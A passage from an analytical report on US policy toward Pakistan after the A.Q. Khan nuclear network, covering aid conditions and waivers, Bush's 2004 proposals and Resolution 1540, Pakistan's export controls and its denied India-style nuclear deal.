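The weaker access clause was already in a House bill of 24 September, two weeks before the commanders met, so the army did not cause the softening. Berman could say that the protest proved him right about how Pakistanis would react if Congress named Khan. McCaul could answer that Congress had given up the demand for access and had angered the army anyway. Both points are fair, but McCaul's is more useful for drafting such a law, because if even a vague reference to Khan was going to cause offence, Congress might as well have asked for something definite.

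### Certificates and waivers, 2011–2014

The limits on security aid first applied in fiscal 2011, and those on arms sales a year later.

| Fiscal year | What the administration did | What stopped | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Certified in March 2011 | After May, some military aid and deliveries | The breakdown after the bin Laden raid |
| 2012 | Neither, until a waiver in September 2012 | New licences and offers for major weapons, for most of the year | Pakistan's links to militants and the wider breakdown |
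| 2013 | Waived on 15 February 2013 | The same licences and offers, for four and a half months | No certificate or waiver until then |
| 2014 | Less clear | No stoppage clearly linked to the nuclear condition | – |

In March 2011, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton certified that Pakistan met all three tests, including cooperation on nuclear supplier networks, although Pakistan had repeatedly declared the Khan case closed. Less than two months later, American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. Pakistan then sharply reduced the number of American military trainers in the country, and the administration suspended about $800 million in military aid, the biggest interruption that year. The administration acted on its own authority, not under section 203, while Clinton's certificate was still in force.

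Relations had worsened by the start of fiscal 2012. In September 2011 Mullen told a Senate committee that Pakistan's intelligence service was supporting the Haqqani network, an insurgent group that attacked American targets in Afghanistan. To issue a certificate, Clinton would have had to tell Congress that Pakistan was making significant efforts against such groups. On 1 October the State Department's arms-export office advised companies not to apply for licences to sell major weapons to Pakistan, because nobody had issued a certificate or a waiver (DDTC's *Notice to Exporters* (2011)). In November, NATO forces killed two dozen Pakistani soldiers at border posts, and Pakistan closed its roads to NATO supplies for Afghanistan until the following July.

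Clinton told Congress in September 2012, the last month of the fiscal year, that national security required a waiver. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Foreign Assistance to Pakistan, and More from CRS* reported that her justification was classified, and quoted congressional researchers as finding that the waiver "appeared extremely difficult to justify" given Pakistan's uneven cooperation. Poor cooperation is a reason not to certify, but a waiver is meant for that situation, and Clinton had to find only that it was important to American security. The more serious objection is that the public could not read her reasons or learn whether the nuclear condition had played any part in them.

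The licensing ban returned on 1 October 2012 and lasted until Deputy Secretary of State Thomas Nides signed the next waiver on 15 February 2013. Officials then resumed considering applications case by case, according to DDTC's *Notice to Exporters* (2013). The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan*, a survey of the aid conditions in force that September, said observers took this waiver as a signal that the two countries were renewing their security relationship after nearly two years of estrangement. The administration was using the waiver to reward a general improvement in relations, which had little to do with supplier networks.

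Congress had meanwhile added another nuclear condition in the spending law for fiscal 2012, which barred its funds from going to Pakistan's government unless the secretary of state certified, among other things, that Pakistan was "preventing the proliferation of nuclear-related material and expertise". This condition covered more kinds of aid than section 203. But it concerned preventing new leaks, so Pakistan could meet it by guarding its laboratories well, even if it said nothing more about Khan. The administration waived this requirement too in September 2012.

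The United States continued to give Pakistan large amounts of aid. According to the Congressional Research Service, aid came to about $1.9 billion in fiscal 2012, not counting Coalition Support Funds, and the administration requested nearly $1.2 billion for fiscal 2014. Members of Congress had wanted to use aid to obtain nuclear cooperation. But when a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in April 2013 about ending aid, he said that would not be a good move, partly because the two countries were working together on nuclear safety and nonproliferation.

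### What gave a condition force

Section 203's one real strength was that aid and arms sales stopped if the administration did nothing. So for most of fiscal 2012, companies could not get licences for major weapons, without any official having to accuse Pakistan of anything.

The nuclear test in section 203 was so easy to pass that it was unlikely to stop aid by itself. The GAO could review a certificate, but the loose wording gave it little to measure Pakistan's cooperation against. Congress wrote much firmer rules on other matters. In January 2013 it banned Coalition Support Fund payments for the months when Pakistan had kept the supply roads closed. The ban required no certification because the dates were on record, and it applied to money that section 203 had not restricted. The same law made payments from a counterinsurgency fund depend on Pakistan not detaining its citizens for helping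 American counterterrorism efforts. It named one of those citizens, Shakil Afridi, a doctor who had helped in the search for bin Laden. The Pentagon could waive that condition, but Congress had now named a Pakistani in an aid law, which Berman had refused to do with Khan.

A firm condition would not necessarily have led Pakistan to make Khan available for an interview. The ban on payments came six months after Pakistan reopened the roads, so it punished the closure without helping to end it. Pakistan also went most of a year without new licences for major American weapons and is not known to have offered an interview with him. That is only weak evidence that pressure would have failed, because Washington never made the licences conditional on an interview. A better-written section 203 could at least have required a public account of what Pakistan had provided and refused, even if Pakistan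 kept Khan away from foreigners.

Section 203 remains in the U.S. Code, but its limits applied only to fiscal years 2011 to 2014, and its nuclear condition expired with them. Old provisions often stay in the Code, which still directs security aid to Pakistan to meet the threat from "the Soviet presence in Afghanistan". Apart from the general sanctions laws, a nuclear condition on aid today would have to come from a more recent law, such as an annual spending act. The spending bills before Congress in 2012 and 2013 repeated the clause about preventing proliferation but contained no request for more information from Pakistan about Khan's network.

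## Bush's seven proposals and Security Council Resolution 1540

The Bush administration's main public response to the Khan network was a set of rules for every country, with no penalty for Pakistan. Bush announced it in a speech at the National Defense University on 11 February 2004, six days after Pakistan pardoned Khan. One of his seven proposals became Security Council Resolution 1540 that April. The resolution requires all states to outlaw and control proliferation by private actors, and it supplied much of the law that had been missing when Khan made his sales.

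### How the speech described Khan

Bush presented Khan as a criminal who had abused his government's trust. He said Khan had earned "a modest salary" from the state, while he and his associates paid for lavish lives by selling nuclear technology, including some designs "stolen from the Pakistani Government". He described Pakistan's leaders as investigators who were interrogating the network's members, and said Musharraf had promised that he would share what he learned and that Pakistan would "never again be a source of proliferation".

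Bush said this was the story "as we know it so far", but by saying "stolen" he treated an open question as settled. If Khan stole the designs, his government was a victim. This account left out any official who might have approved a sale. It also excused the state's negligence, because Bush did not ask how the head of a government laboratory had shipped its machines abroad for years without anyone stopping him. Boucher had said on the day of the pardon that he would expect investigators to examine who in the government had known, but Bush did not raise the matter six days later.

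The Arms Control Association's *Bush Outlines Proposals to Stem Proliferation* pointed out that Bush did not mention Khan's pardon. Bush promised to bring traffickers to justice and told them, "We will find you," although Khan's location was already known.

Near the end of the speech, Bush said that countries breaking nuclear rules should not help enforce them, and that a country under investigation should therefore not sit on the IAEA's board. Washington was then relying on Pakistan to investigate its own laboratory. Bush's position was consistent only if Pakistan's government had broken no rules, so it depended on the claim of theft.

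Bush also described the danger mainly as terrorists obtaining a bomb, although Khan's three confirmed customers were all governments. This emphasis on terrorists carried over into Resolution 1540.

### The seven proposals and their results

Some of the proposals were older than the scandal. In May 2003, Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members cooperate to stop shipments of dangerous weapons and related goods at sea, in the air and on land. He had first asked the UN for a resolution that September.

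In the table, "reprocessing" means extracting plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, from used reactor fuel. The Additional Protocol is an agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities to the IAEA and lets inspectors visit more places.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the Proliferation Security Initiative from shipments to the networks behind them | Partly achieved: members agreed in 2004 to add police cooperation, and more than 100 states now support the initiative, but it has no staff or legal powers of its own |
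| Pass a Security Council resolution against proliferation | Achieved on 28 April 2004 |
| Expand programmes that secure dangerous materials and employ former weapons scientists | Largely achieved: the G8 countries extended their programme beyond the former Soviet Union and, in 2011, beyond its original ten years |
| Stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without working plants | No ban: in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group instead agreed on conditions for buyers, including NPT membership |
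| Make the Additional Protocol a condition of buying civilian nuclear equipment | Mostly failed: the suppliers require it, or an approved regional arrangement, only for enrichment and reprocessing sales |
| Create a special IAEA committee on safeguards and verification | Short-lived: the board set one up in 2005, and it lapsed in 2007 without agreeing on recommendations |
| Bar states under investigation from the IAEA board | Failed: the board never adopted the rule |

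Gary Samore, a proliferation specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, predicted part of this pattern the day after the speech. In RFE/RL's *U.S.: Bush Proposes Major New Initiatives To Stop Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), he expected police cooperation and wider work on loose nuclear material to go ahead. He doubted the enrichment ban would, because the suppliers' group decides by consensus and members such as Brazil and South Korea were interested in enriching uranium. He also expected suppliers to readily demand stronger safeguards as a condition of civilian trade, which proved too hopeful.

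Specialists also disagreed about whether the enrichment ban was compatible with the NPT. The Arms Control Association thought it conflicted with the treaty's central bargain, which offers members "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. In *President Bush Strikes the Proper Balance on Non-Proliferation Policy*, a Heritage Foundation analysis, Spring (2004) replied that the treaty does not require any particular type of cooperation, so suppliers could offer reactors and fuel instead of centrifuges. Spring's reading is arguable, but the ban would still have created a political problem by permanently dividing the treaty's members into those that already had enrichment plants and those that could not buy them.

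The ban would also have done little to stop a seller like Khan. It would have applied to sales by the group's 40 member governments, but Iran, Libya and North Korea had bought their centrifuges from Khan, and Pakistan was not a member. Many of his suppliers worked in member countries, but they had deceived or ignored the export authorities there, and a new restriction on lawful sales would not have stopped them from doing so.

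The proposal to expand interdiction addressed the problem more directly. The White House credited the initiative with the seizure of the *BBC China*, which showed that governments could stop a shipment when the shipowner's country cooperated. But stopping ships does nothing about designs on a computer disk and little about goods on official aircraft, and Khan's network had used both. Bush therefore had good reason to want the initiative to pursue people as well as cargo. The White House's *Global Message* (2004), a summary issued the next day, went further and called for an "Interpol-like task force", which the initiative's members never created.

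Bush's proposals included no specific increase in funding. According to the Arms Control Association, American spending on securing and reducing weapons of mass destruction worldwide had stayed at about $1 billion a year. Steny Hoyer, a senior House Democrat, complained that the administration's new budget request for the Pentagon's work on Soviet-era weapons was roughly $42 million lower than the year before.

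### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures in response to threats to peace. Chatham House, a London research institute, explained that the council could use this power because it had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction to be such a threat. Pakistan had avoided the NPT's obligations by never signing the treaty, but as a UN member it could not opt out of the resolution.

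The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) imposes three main duties:

- States must not support non-state actors who try to obtain, make, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles and other unmanned systems that deliver them.
- They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them.
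- They must control weapons and related materials at home. This includes keeping account of them, guarding them, policing borders, and regulating exports, transit, re-export, brokering and finance.

The duty to control materials matters most for a trade like Khan's. His goods passed through Dubai, his deputy was a broker, and his suppliers hid the final customer behind front companies. The resolution requires states to regulate transit, brokering and end users. "Related materials" also includes technology covered by international arrangements or national control lists, so it can cover centrifuge drawings, which the NPT's export rule may not.

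But for breaches of export controls, the resolution lets a state choose "criminal or civil penalties". A government could therefore comply by fining a dealer in centrifuge parts, provided it considered the fine appropriate. The resolution does little to prevent more sentences as light as those Khan's associates received.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A government scientist who sells centrifuges without the state's lawful authorisation is therefore a non-state actor, even if he runs a state laboratory. This closely fits Bush's description of Khan. Under the rules on state responsibility, however, much of the same conduct would count as the state's own.

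A sale secretly ordered by a general would be harder to classify. If the general had no legal power to approve it, the seller would probably still count as a non-state actor, and the general would have been helping him. If a government had lawfully authorised a sale to another government, the bans on non-state actors would not apply. The duty to prevent proliferation through domestic controls might still cover such a sale, but the resolution does not plainly prohibit one state from selling centrifuges to another.

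The resolution also sets no penalty for a state that fails to comply. It created a committee of all the council's members, at first for two years, and asked governments to report to the committee within six months. The committee could examine those reports but not punish anyone. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* noted that the text does not specify what makes a law "appropriate" or "effective", so each government decides for itself.

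An American official told the magazine that the resolution was "the toughest mandate" the UN could give. Gunter Pleuger, the German ambassador, said that punishing a state for ignoring it would take another council decision. The resolution does bind states, but any of the five permanent members can protect a country by vetoing a penalty.

### Pakistan and the word "henceforth"

Pakistan held one of the council's ten temporary seats in 2004 and was the member most uneasy about the resolution. The United States had spent nearly three months drafting it and another three persuading the other permanent members to support it. The United States wanted a vote in April because Pakistan would take over the council's presidency in May.

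According to RFE/RL (2004), Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said in a debate on 22 April that the threat of private actors acquiring such weapons was not imminent and that existing treaties already dealt with it. Khan had confessed on television eleven weeks earlier. The deputy American ambassador, James Cunningham, answered that black-market dealers were offering plans and materials to the highest bidder.

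Akram objected more strongly to the council itself. He said five states with nuclear weapons and a veto were not the right body to oversee nonproliferation or disarmament. India worried that the council was starting to legislate for the world. Fifteen governments were indeed about to write rules for more than 190, and the council could not enforce those rules against its own permanent members. The Acronym Institute judged that later drafts had met many of these concerns but that some distrust remained, perhaps more because of how the sponsors had negotiated the text than its content.

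Pakistan also feared that the resolution could be used to justify sanctions or force against governments, or to press Pakistan to give up its arsenal. The sponsors revised the text three times. They narrowed a passage urging all states to adopt the arms control treaties so that it applied only to countries that had already joined them, and they added the word "henceforth" to the preamble. In the speech explaining Pakistan's vote, *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Akram (2004) said that adding "henceforth" made it explicit that the resolution was "not retroactive".

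The preamble is less explicit than that, saying only that the council is determined "to facilitate henceforth an effective response to global threats". Pakistan probably gained little in law, because new obligations do not normally apply to past conduct, but the political gain was larger. Arms Control Today concluded that Pakistan wanted to protect itself from punishment or further demands over Khan, and the change let it say that the council had agreed to look only forward. Akram voted for the resolution, then announced that Pakistan would accept no "demand for access, much less inspections" at its nuclear sites and would withhold any information that might harm its national security or interests.

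The assurance did not cover everything left of the network. In April 2004 copies of its drawings were still in circulation and some of Libya's parts were missing. From then on, the resolution obliged every state to combat trafficking in such items, "including through international cooperation when necessary". Washington could have argued that Pakistan now had a legal duty to help trace them, whatever the date of the original sale. Pakistan would have answered that the same clause leaves these efforts to each country's own laws. Pakistan might still not have made Khan available, but the argument would have given the United States a legal basis for its questions, which it had lacked in February.

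### Pakistan's export control law

Pakistan's foreign ministry prepared new export controls in response to American and IAEA concerns, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. The government introduced the bill on 7 June 2004 and parliament passed it in September. The law took effect on 23 September, the day it received the president's assent, according to SECDIV, the Pakistani agency that now administers it. Pakistan asked the IAEA to circulate the text to other governments, and the agency did so in its *Information Circular INFCIRC/636* (2004).

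The law covers goods, technology, material and equipment related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems. An offender faces up to 14 years in prison, a fine of 5 million rupees (about $86,500 at the time) and the loss of all property, whereas Khan had kept his money and house seven months earlier.

Pakistani exporters need approval from the foreign ministry's Strategic Export Control Division (SECDIV) before they can sell anything on the control lists. Pakistan has continued to revise these lists, as Arab News reported in *Pakistan updates export control lists to align with global non-proliferation rules*. *Pakistan Export Control Information*, a page from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, describes the lists as consistent with the guidelines of three of the four main suppliers' groups, although Pakistan belongs to none. The exception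 is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology.

This was a real reform, since a Pakistani scientist who offered centrifuges abroad today would be breaking a specific law that carries a heavy sentence. But good lists do not show that officials would enforce them against someone as powerful as Khan, whose own staff had guarded the laboratory he was selling from. Akram had told the council in April, before the new law existed, that Pakistan's laws already controlled nuclear materials and that violators could be prosecuted. If he was right, a gap in the law was not the main reason Khan and his colleagues escaped trial.

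### Implementation since 2004

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the committee a first report on their laws and controls, and 157 had named an official contact. These figures come from Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the council. They show that nearly every government accepts the duty to report, which was not certain in 2004, but they do not measure how many inspect cargo or prosecute brokers.

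The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, the transit and manufacturing countries most important to Khan, eventually adopted export control laws, the Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. American pressure probably contributed to both, so the laws cannot be credited entirely to the resolution, but the resolution gave Washington a rule to cite that applied to every country.

Pakistan now supports Resolution 1540. In a statement to the committee that did not mention Khan, Pakistan (2025) said the resolution had a "pivotal role" in preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It had submitted six reports, hosted a regional seminar and offered technical help to other countries. It still objected to export control groups that behave like "exclusive clubs".

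The committee was meant to be temporary, but the council has repeatedly renewed it. Its mandate now runs until 30 November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*, and it has to complete a full review of the resolution by December 2027. In March 2026 it was poorly prepared for that work, because the council had not yet agreed on a chair for the year and only six of the nine expert posts were filled.

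The members also disagree about how closely the committee should supervise its experts. The United States wants less supervision, while Russia insists on strict direction. Any member can block the experts' proposals by objecting. The United States complained in November 2025 that a single member had kept the experts away from regional meetings, and the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* called such objections "unwarranted". If one member can stop experts from attending meetings, the committee is unlikely to confront a state that shelters a proliferator.

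### General rules and accountability

The case for general rules rests on the network's spread across several countries. Sanctions on Pakistan would not have closed the Malaysian factory or the front companies in Dubai, and the next seller might come from another country. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, made a related argument in *The New York Times* the day after Bush's speech. In the article, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *President Bush and Mohamed ElBaradei on WMD Proliferation* (2004), he described existing export controls as a "gentlemen's agreement" that left out many countries with growing industries. He wanted binding controls for all countries and criminal penalties for people who help others proliferate.

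Resolution 1540 achieved part of this within three months. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and Pakistan could have declined to join. ElBaradei supported tighter controls but did not endorse Bush's whole approach. He also wanted the nuclear powers to disarm, and he objected to treating some countries' weapons as acceptable and others' as immoral.

Critics of the administration could accept all of this and still object that the rules replaced accountability for what had already happened. New export laws could not establish who had approved Khan's sales, recover his drawings or identify another customer. Bush's description of the affair as a gap in the world's laws also drew attention away from Pakistan, which was holding Khan, the main witness. Resolution 1540 then set rules for Pakistan's future conduct without requiring it to account for past sales.

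The two remedies served different purposes, and the administration could have pursued both. Pressing Pakistan over Khan at the same time might have led it to fight the resolution, which is the administration's best defence, but Pakistan had no veto. The resolution needed nine of the council's fifteen votes and no objection from a permanent member, and all five permanent members had agreed on a draft before Pakistan won its changes. A Pakistani vote against it would have been embarrassing, since unanimity helped answer the complaint that the council was overreaching, but the resolution would still have become law.

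## The refusal of an India-style nuclear deal for Pakistan

Fifteen months after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which set rules for every country, the Bush administration moved to exempt India from the rules on nuclear trade. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and has never received it. If Khan's sales were the reason, the refusal was a penalty for them, though it came later than the critics wanted and without formal sanctions.

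### What India obtained

India, like Pakistan, had built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, members could sell reactors and fuel to such a country only if it put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, which no country with an arsenal would do. American law imposed much the same condition.

President Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced their plan for a nuclear deal in July 2005 and settled the main terms in New Delhi on 2 March 2006. RFE/RL (2006) reported that the deal opened the way to lifting the American ban on selling India civilian nuclear technology. Congress then changed the law, and in September 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from its safeguards rule. In return, India let inspectors into the facilities it classed as civilian. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and not to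 pass enrichment technology to countries that lacked it. After Khan, Pakistan would have struggled to make that last promise convincingly.

India did not have to limit its arsenal. Eight of its power reactors and its breeder reactors, which can produce extra plutonium, stayed outside inspection, according to a July 2026 article for CISS, a Pakistani research centre. Kerr and Nikitin explained that the trade could also help India's weapons programme indirectly, because if India fuels its inspected reactors with imported uranium, it has more of its own left for bombs.

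### Pakistan's requests, 2006–2015

Bush went from India to Islamabad, where Musharraf asked him about civilian nuclear power. At their news conference on 4 March, Bush said he had explained that Pakistan and India were "different countries with different needs and different histories", according to the White House transcript, *President Bush and President Musharraf of Pakistan Discuss Strengthened Relationship* (2006). The Associated Press' *Bush says Pakistan unfaltering in fighting terrorism* (2006) reported that the White House called this a diplomatic way of saying no, at least for now.

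Rediff took "histories" to mean the two countries' nuclear records. The Indian defence institute IDSA blamed Pakistan's "dismal non-proliferation record" in *George Bush Puts Pakistan and Pervez Musharraf Out in the Cold*. Their reading was probably right, but it was the one most favourable to India. Bush did not mention Khan, and at the same news conference he called Pakistan "an important partner in fighting proliferation".

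Pakistan tried again in March 2010, sending the Obama administration a 56-page list of requests that included a civilian nuclear deal, The Hindu reported. Pakistan wanted more than electricity from the deal. An aide to the army chief, General Ashfaq Kayani, told The Wall Street Journal that Pakistan wanted the United States "to recognize Pakistan's nuclear status", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Presses Case for U.S. Nuclear Deal*. The State Department denied that any talks on a deal had taken place, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called the matter "complicated".

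Clinton was blunter that July, telling a public meeting in Islamabad that Khan's case "raises red flags for people around the world", according to Deccan Herald's *Pak must address proliferation concerns*. She also complained that Pakistan alone was blocking talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Rediff's *Pak must allay world's concerns on its N-plans* (2010) took her to mean that Pakistan would have to address both matters before it could have a nuclear deal.

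Yet on the same day she told Pakistani journalists that Washington would work with their government on civilian nuclear energy, and that doing so with India had taken years. Dalton (2010) quoted the transcript in *US 'Will Work With Pakistan' On Civil Nuclear Energy, Says Clinton*. The two remarks are consistent if Khan's record was an obstacle that Pakistan could eventually overcome, but she did not explain how in either report. For the time being, her department did not support changing the suppliers' rules for Pakistan.

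In October 2015 the columnist David Ignatius reported in The Washington Post that the United States and Pakistan were discussing a nuclear agreement. Perkovich (2015) summarised the press accounts in testimony to a House subcommittee, *Civil Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan*. Washington reportedly wanted Pakistan to cap its arsenal, give up deploying small battlefield weapons and limit the range of its missiles. In return, Washington might try to remove the restrictions on nuclear trade and support Pakistan's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

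American officials played down the prospect of a deal. One "categorically" denied negotiating a nuclear trade agreement or seeking an exemption for Pakistan, according to Rediff (2015). Oneindia's *Prospect of civil nuclear deal with Pakistan unlikely* reported that the White House spokesman, Josh Earnest, said he "would not be overly excited" about the prospects but confirmed talks on nuclear safety and security.

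Sartaj Aziz, the Pakistani prime minister's foreign affairs adviser, privately gave a different account to the economist Shahid Javed Burki, who repeated it in the Toyo Keizai column *The Pakistani Nuclear Deal That Wasn't*. Aziz thought the White House had pushed for a draft joint statement because it wanted "another 'nuclear feather'" in Obama's cap after the agreement with Iran. According to the column, Washington would have pressed the suppliers' group for a waiver, but no deal followed. Both accounts could be true if the White House was exploring terms informally and its officials did not count that as negotiating.

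### The contest over membership

In May 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Pakistan applied about a week later. The United States backed India. The group decides by consensus, and China, a member since 2004, wanted members to agree first on how to treat any applicant outside the NPT. The group met in Seoul that June and admitted neither country. In June 2026 India was still seeking promises of support and received one from Slovakia, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

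India already had its exemption, so joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group would mainly bring it status and a say in the rules. But it would also give India a veto. Perkovich had warned that India could use it to block Pakistan's membership permanently, and he wanted the group to set criteria that would prevent this.

The contest over membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is poor evidence of how much Khan harmed Pakistan, because India is still outside the group too. The two countries differ because the group exempted India from its export rules in 2008 and has not done the same for Pakistan.

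### Whether Khan's record was decisive

Officials and analysts gave several reasons for treating the two countries differently. They varied in how much Pakistan could do about them.

| Reason | Who gave it | Could Pakistan have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Khan's sales | Clinton in 2010; Perkovich | Only by disclosing more and showing that its controls had improved |
| The growing arsenal and the blocked treaty talks | Clinton, on the talks; the reported American terms of 2015, on the arsenal | Yes, but at what its army saw as a military cost |
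| Shelter for militant groups | Perkovich | Yes, at least in part |
| India's larger market for reactors and arms | Perkovich | No |
| India's value as a counterweight to China | Perkovich, citing supporters of the India deal | No |

Pakistan might well have been refused an exemption even if Khan had never sold a centrifuge. India's exemption took three years, a change in American law and the consent of every government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Bush administration made that effort because it hoped India would buy American reactors and help balance China. Pakistan was a close partner of China, and Perkovich doubted that it could pay for reactors costing billions of dollars. Israel, which is also outside the NPT, has no exemption either, even though it is a much closer American partner and has no Khan network in its past. However, it has not campaigned for one as openly as Pakistan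 has.

Khan's record may still have contributed to the refusal. Between 2004 and 2006 Washington was generous to Pakistan with aid, arms and allied status despite Khan, but it refused nuclear trade, the subject to which his record was most relevant. The record also gave opponents of any later deal an easy argument. In 2015, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan proven itself to be deceitful, deceptive*, an American lawmaker called Pakistan "a Benedict Arnold ally", after the American general who defected to the British, and wrote that it could not be trusted with a nuclear agreement.

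Bush would very probably have refused Pakistan in 2006 even without the Khan affair, because Washington had less reason to make a deal with Pakistan than with India. The affair made the refusal easier to justify and harder to reverse. It probably mattered most in 2010, when the United States badly needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and had more reason to offer it something. By 2015 Pakistan's arsenal seems to have mattered more than the affair, since none of the terms Perkovich listed concerned Khan's network.

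Public estimates of Pakistan's arsenal rose from about 60 warheads in early 2010 to between 90 and 110 in mid-2011, according to Kerr and Nikitin's reports. The increase partly reflects new estimates, but American officials confirmed that the stockpile was growing. Pakistani officials had suggested in April 2006 that they might need more or better weapons because of the India deal. Kerr and Nikitin thought it unclear whether the deal had caused the expansion. If it had, the United States helped create one of its own reasons for refusing Pakistan a similar deal.

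### Pakistan's reply and the proposals for a conditional deal

Pakistan complains that it is still being punished for one man's acts while the world has forgiven India's nuclear test of 1974. India made that bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to the test, and the group later granted India the exemption.

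Zahir Kazmi, an adviser at the military body that manages Pakistan's arsenal, wrote the article for CISS in a personal capacity. He argued that the exemption put strategic partnership above rules that were supposed to be universal. In January 2015, Aziz had similarly objected to "another country-specific exemption" for India, Arab News reported.

Perkovich's first answer was that India had not supplied North Korea, Libya and Iran. This difference is important because India misused an import to build its own bomb, while Khan helped three other countries towards theirs. Kazmi's article does not mention Khan. But Kazmi has a point about the rules, because India's market and its rivalry with China had nothing to do with its nuclear conduct.

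The claim that Khan acted alone also helps Pakistan less in seeking a nuclear deal than it did in arguing against sanctions. A government can reasonably refuse to sell reactors because the buyer failed to control its own laboratory, even without proof that the buyer's leaders approved an earlier crime. Pakistan's better argument is that this failure is more than twenty years old and that the country has since tightened its export controls.

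Perkovich proposed letting Pakistan qualify for a nuclear deal by meeting certain conditions. The suppliers' group could set the same criteria for every nuclear-armed country outside the NPT, including India, covering the security of nuclear material, export controls and limits on the arsenal. Alternatively, Pakistan could negotiate a separate bargain, like the one Obama was reportedly exploring. Perkovich argued that telling Pakistan it could never qualify would remove a reason for it to improve its controls.

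Kazmi objected that Western analysts saw a need for conditions only after India had obtained its exemption. This objection is stronger against the separate bargain than against common criteria. Perkovich himself expected Pakistan to refuse limits on its weapons that India did not share, since its leaders judged every offer by comparison with India.

Washington could instead have asked Pakistan to disclose information about Khan's customers or allow an interview with him. Pakistan could have done either without giving up any warheads. But there is no public sign that anyone offered it nuclear trade in exchange. In 2009 Ellen Tauscher, Obama's nominee to run arms control policy, told the Senate that the administration opposed making even aid conditional on access to Khan. She said the United States had learned "a great deal" about the network without it, according to Kerr and Nikitin. The prospect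 of a nuclear deal might have tempted Pakistan's army more than aid did, because a deal would have brought the recognition that Kayani's aide had asked for.

### The withheld deal as a penalty

Perkovich wrote that continuing to isolate Pakistan would "to some extent punish the country forever". Withholding a benefit has advantages as a punishment. The president does not have to make a finding against anyone or ask Congress for a vote. Aid and intelligence cooperation can continue, and a refusal to sell reactors is unlikely to provoke large protests in Pakistan.

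However, the refusal penalized Pakistan for Khan's sales only if Pakistan would otherwise have received the deal, which is doubtful. It is also a weak deterrent, because other governments would have to see the connection between the refusal and the sales. Bush never stated that connection, and Clinton mixed it with a complaint about treaty talks. Most countries also have no prospect of an India-style exemption, so the threat of losing one would not deter them.

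China further reduced the effect of the refusal on Pakistan. In 2010 it was planning to sell Pakistan two more reactors for the Chashma site, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group voiced concern at a meeting in New Zealand. American officials avoided taking a strong position, according to Global Issues' *White House Low-Key on China-Pakistan Nuke Deal* (2010). A month later one of them told Congress that the sale appeared inconsistent with the group's guidelines. China maintained that an agreement made before it joined the group covered the reactors, and it built them. Washington was in a weak position to object because it had recently persuaded the same group to make an exception for India.

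Pakistan now runs six Chinese-built power reactors, all under IAEA safeguards. A Pakistani diplomat, Syed Atif Raza, told the UN General Assembly in October 2026 that they supplied about 20 per cent of national energy needs, presumably meaning electricity. He also repeated Pakistan's call for nuclear cooperation without discrimination, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for equitable, non-discriminatory civil nuclear cooperation at UN* (2026). Perkovich doubted that companies from any country but China would have built reactors in Pakistan even if the rules had allowed it. The refusal therefore mainly denied Pakistan status, a choice of suppliers and access to the world uranium market.

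Pakistan has seldom been more useful to Washington than now. ThePrint's *Crypto deal to Texas crude & F-16 upgrades* described relations as improving rapidly during President Donald Trump's second term, with agreements on defence, trade and energy. Pakistan's government mediated the preliminary agreement to end the war between the United States and Iran, and its prime minister signed it in June 2026, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026).

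Trump is willing to use nuclear trade as a diplomatic reward. In July his energy secretary signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, and Trump then made it contingent on the kingdom recognising Israel (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). Saudi Arabia, unlike Pakistan, belongs to the NPT, so it does not need an India-style exemption. Trump has announced no such deal for Pakistan. Khan's record may still be part of the reason, but an offer to Pakistan would also offend India. In 2015 one Indian told Perkovich that India did not want to join any "club that would have Pakistan in it".

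## Whether counterterrorism cooperation was worth the price

The United States accepted Khan's pardon partly to keep Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. In doing so, it gave up the information that Pakistan withheld about his network, along with any deterrent effect of a tougher response. Leniency was justified only if Pakistan's help was valuable and Washington would have lost it by pressing harder. Washington also provided Pakistan with about $34.2 billion in aid and military reimbursements from fiscal 2002 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019). But most of that money was for the Afghan war and for development, and the United States would probably have spent much of it even if Khan had sold nothing.

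### What Pakistan delivered

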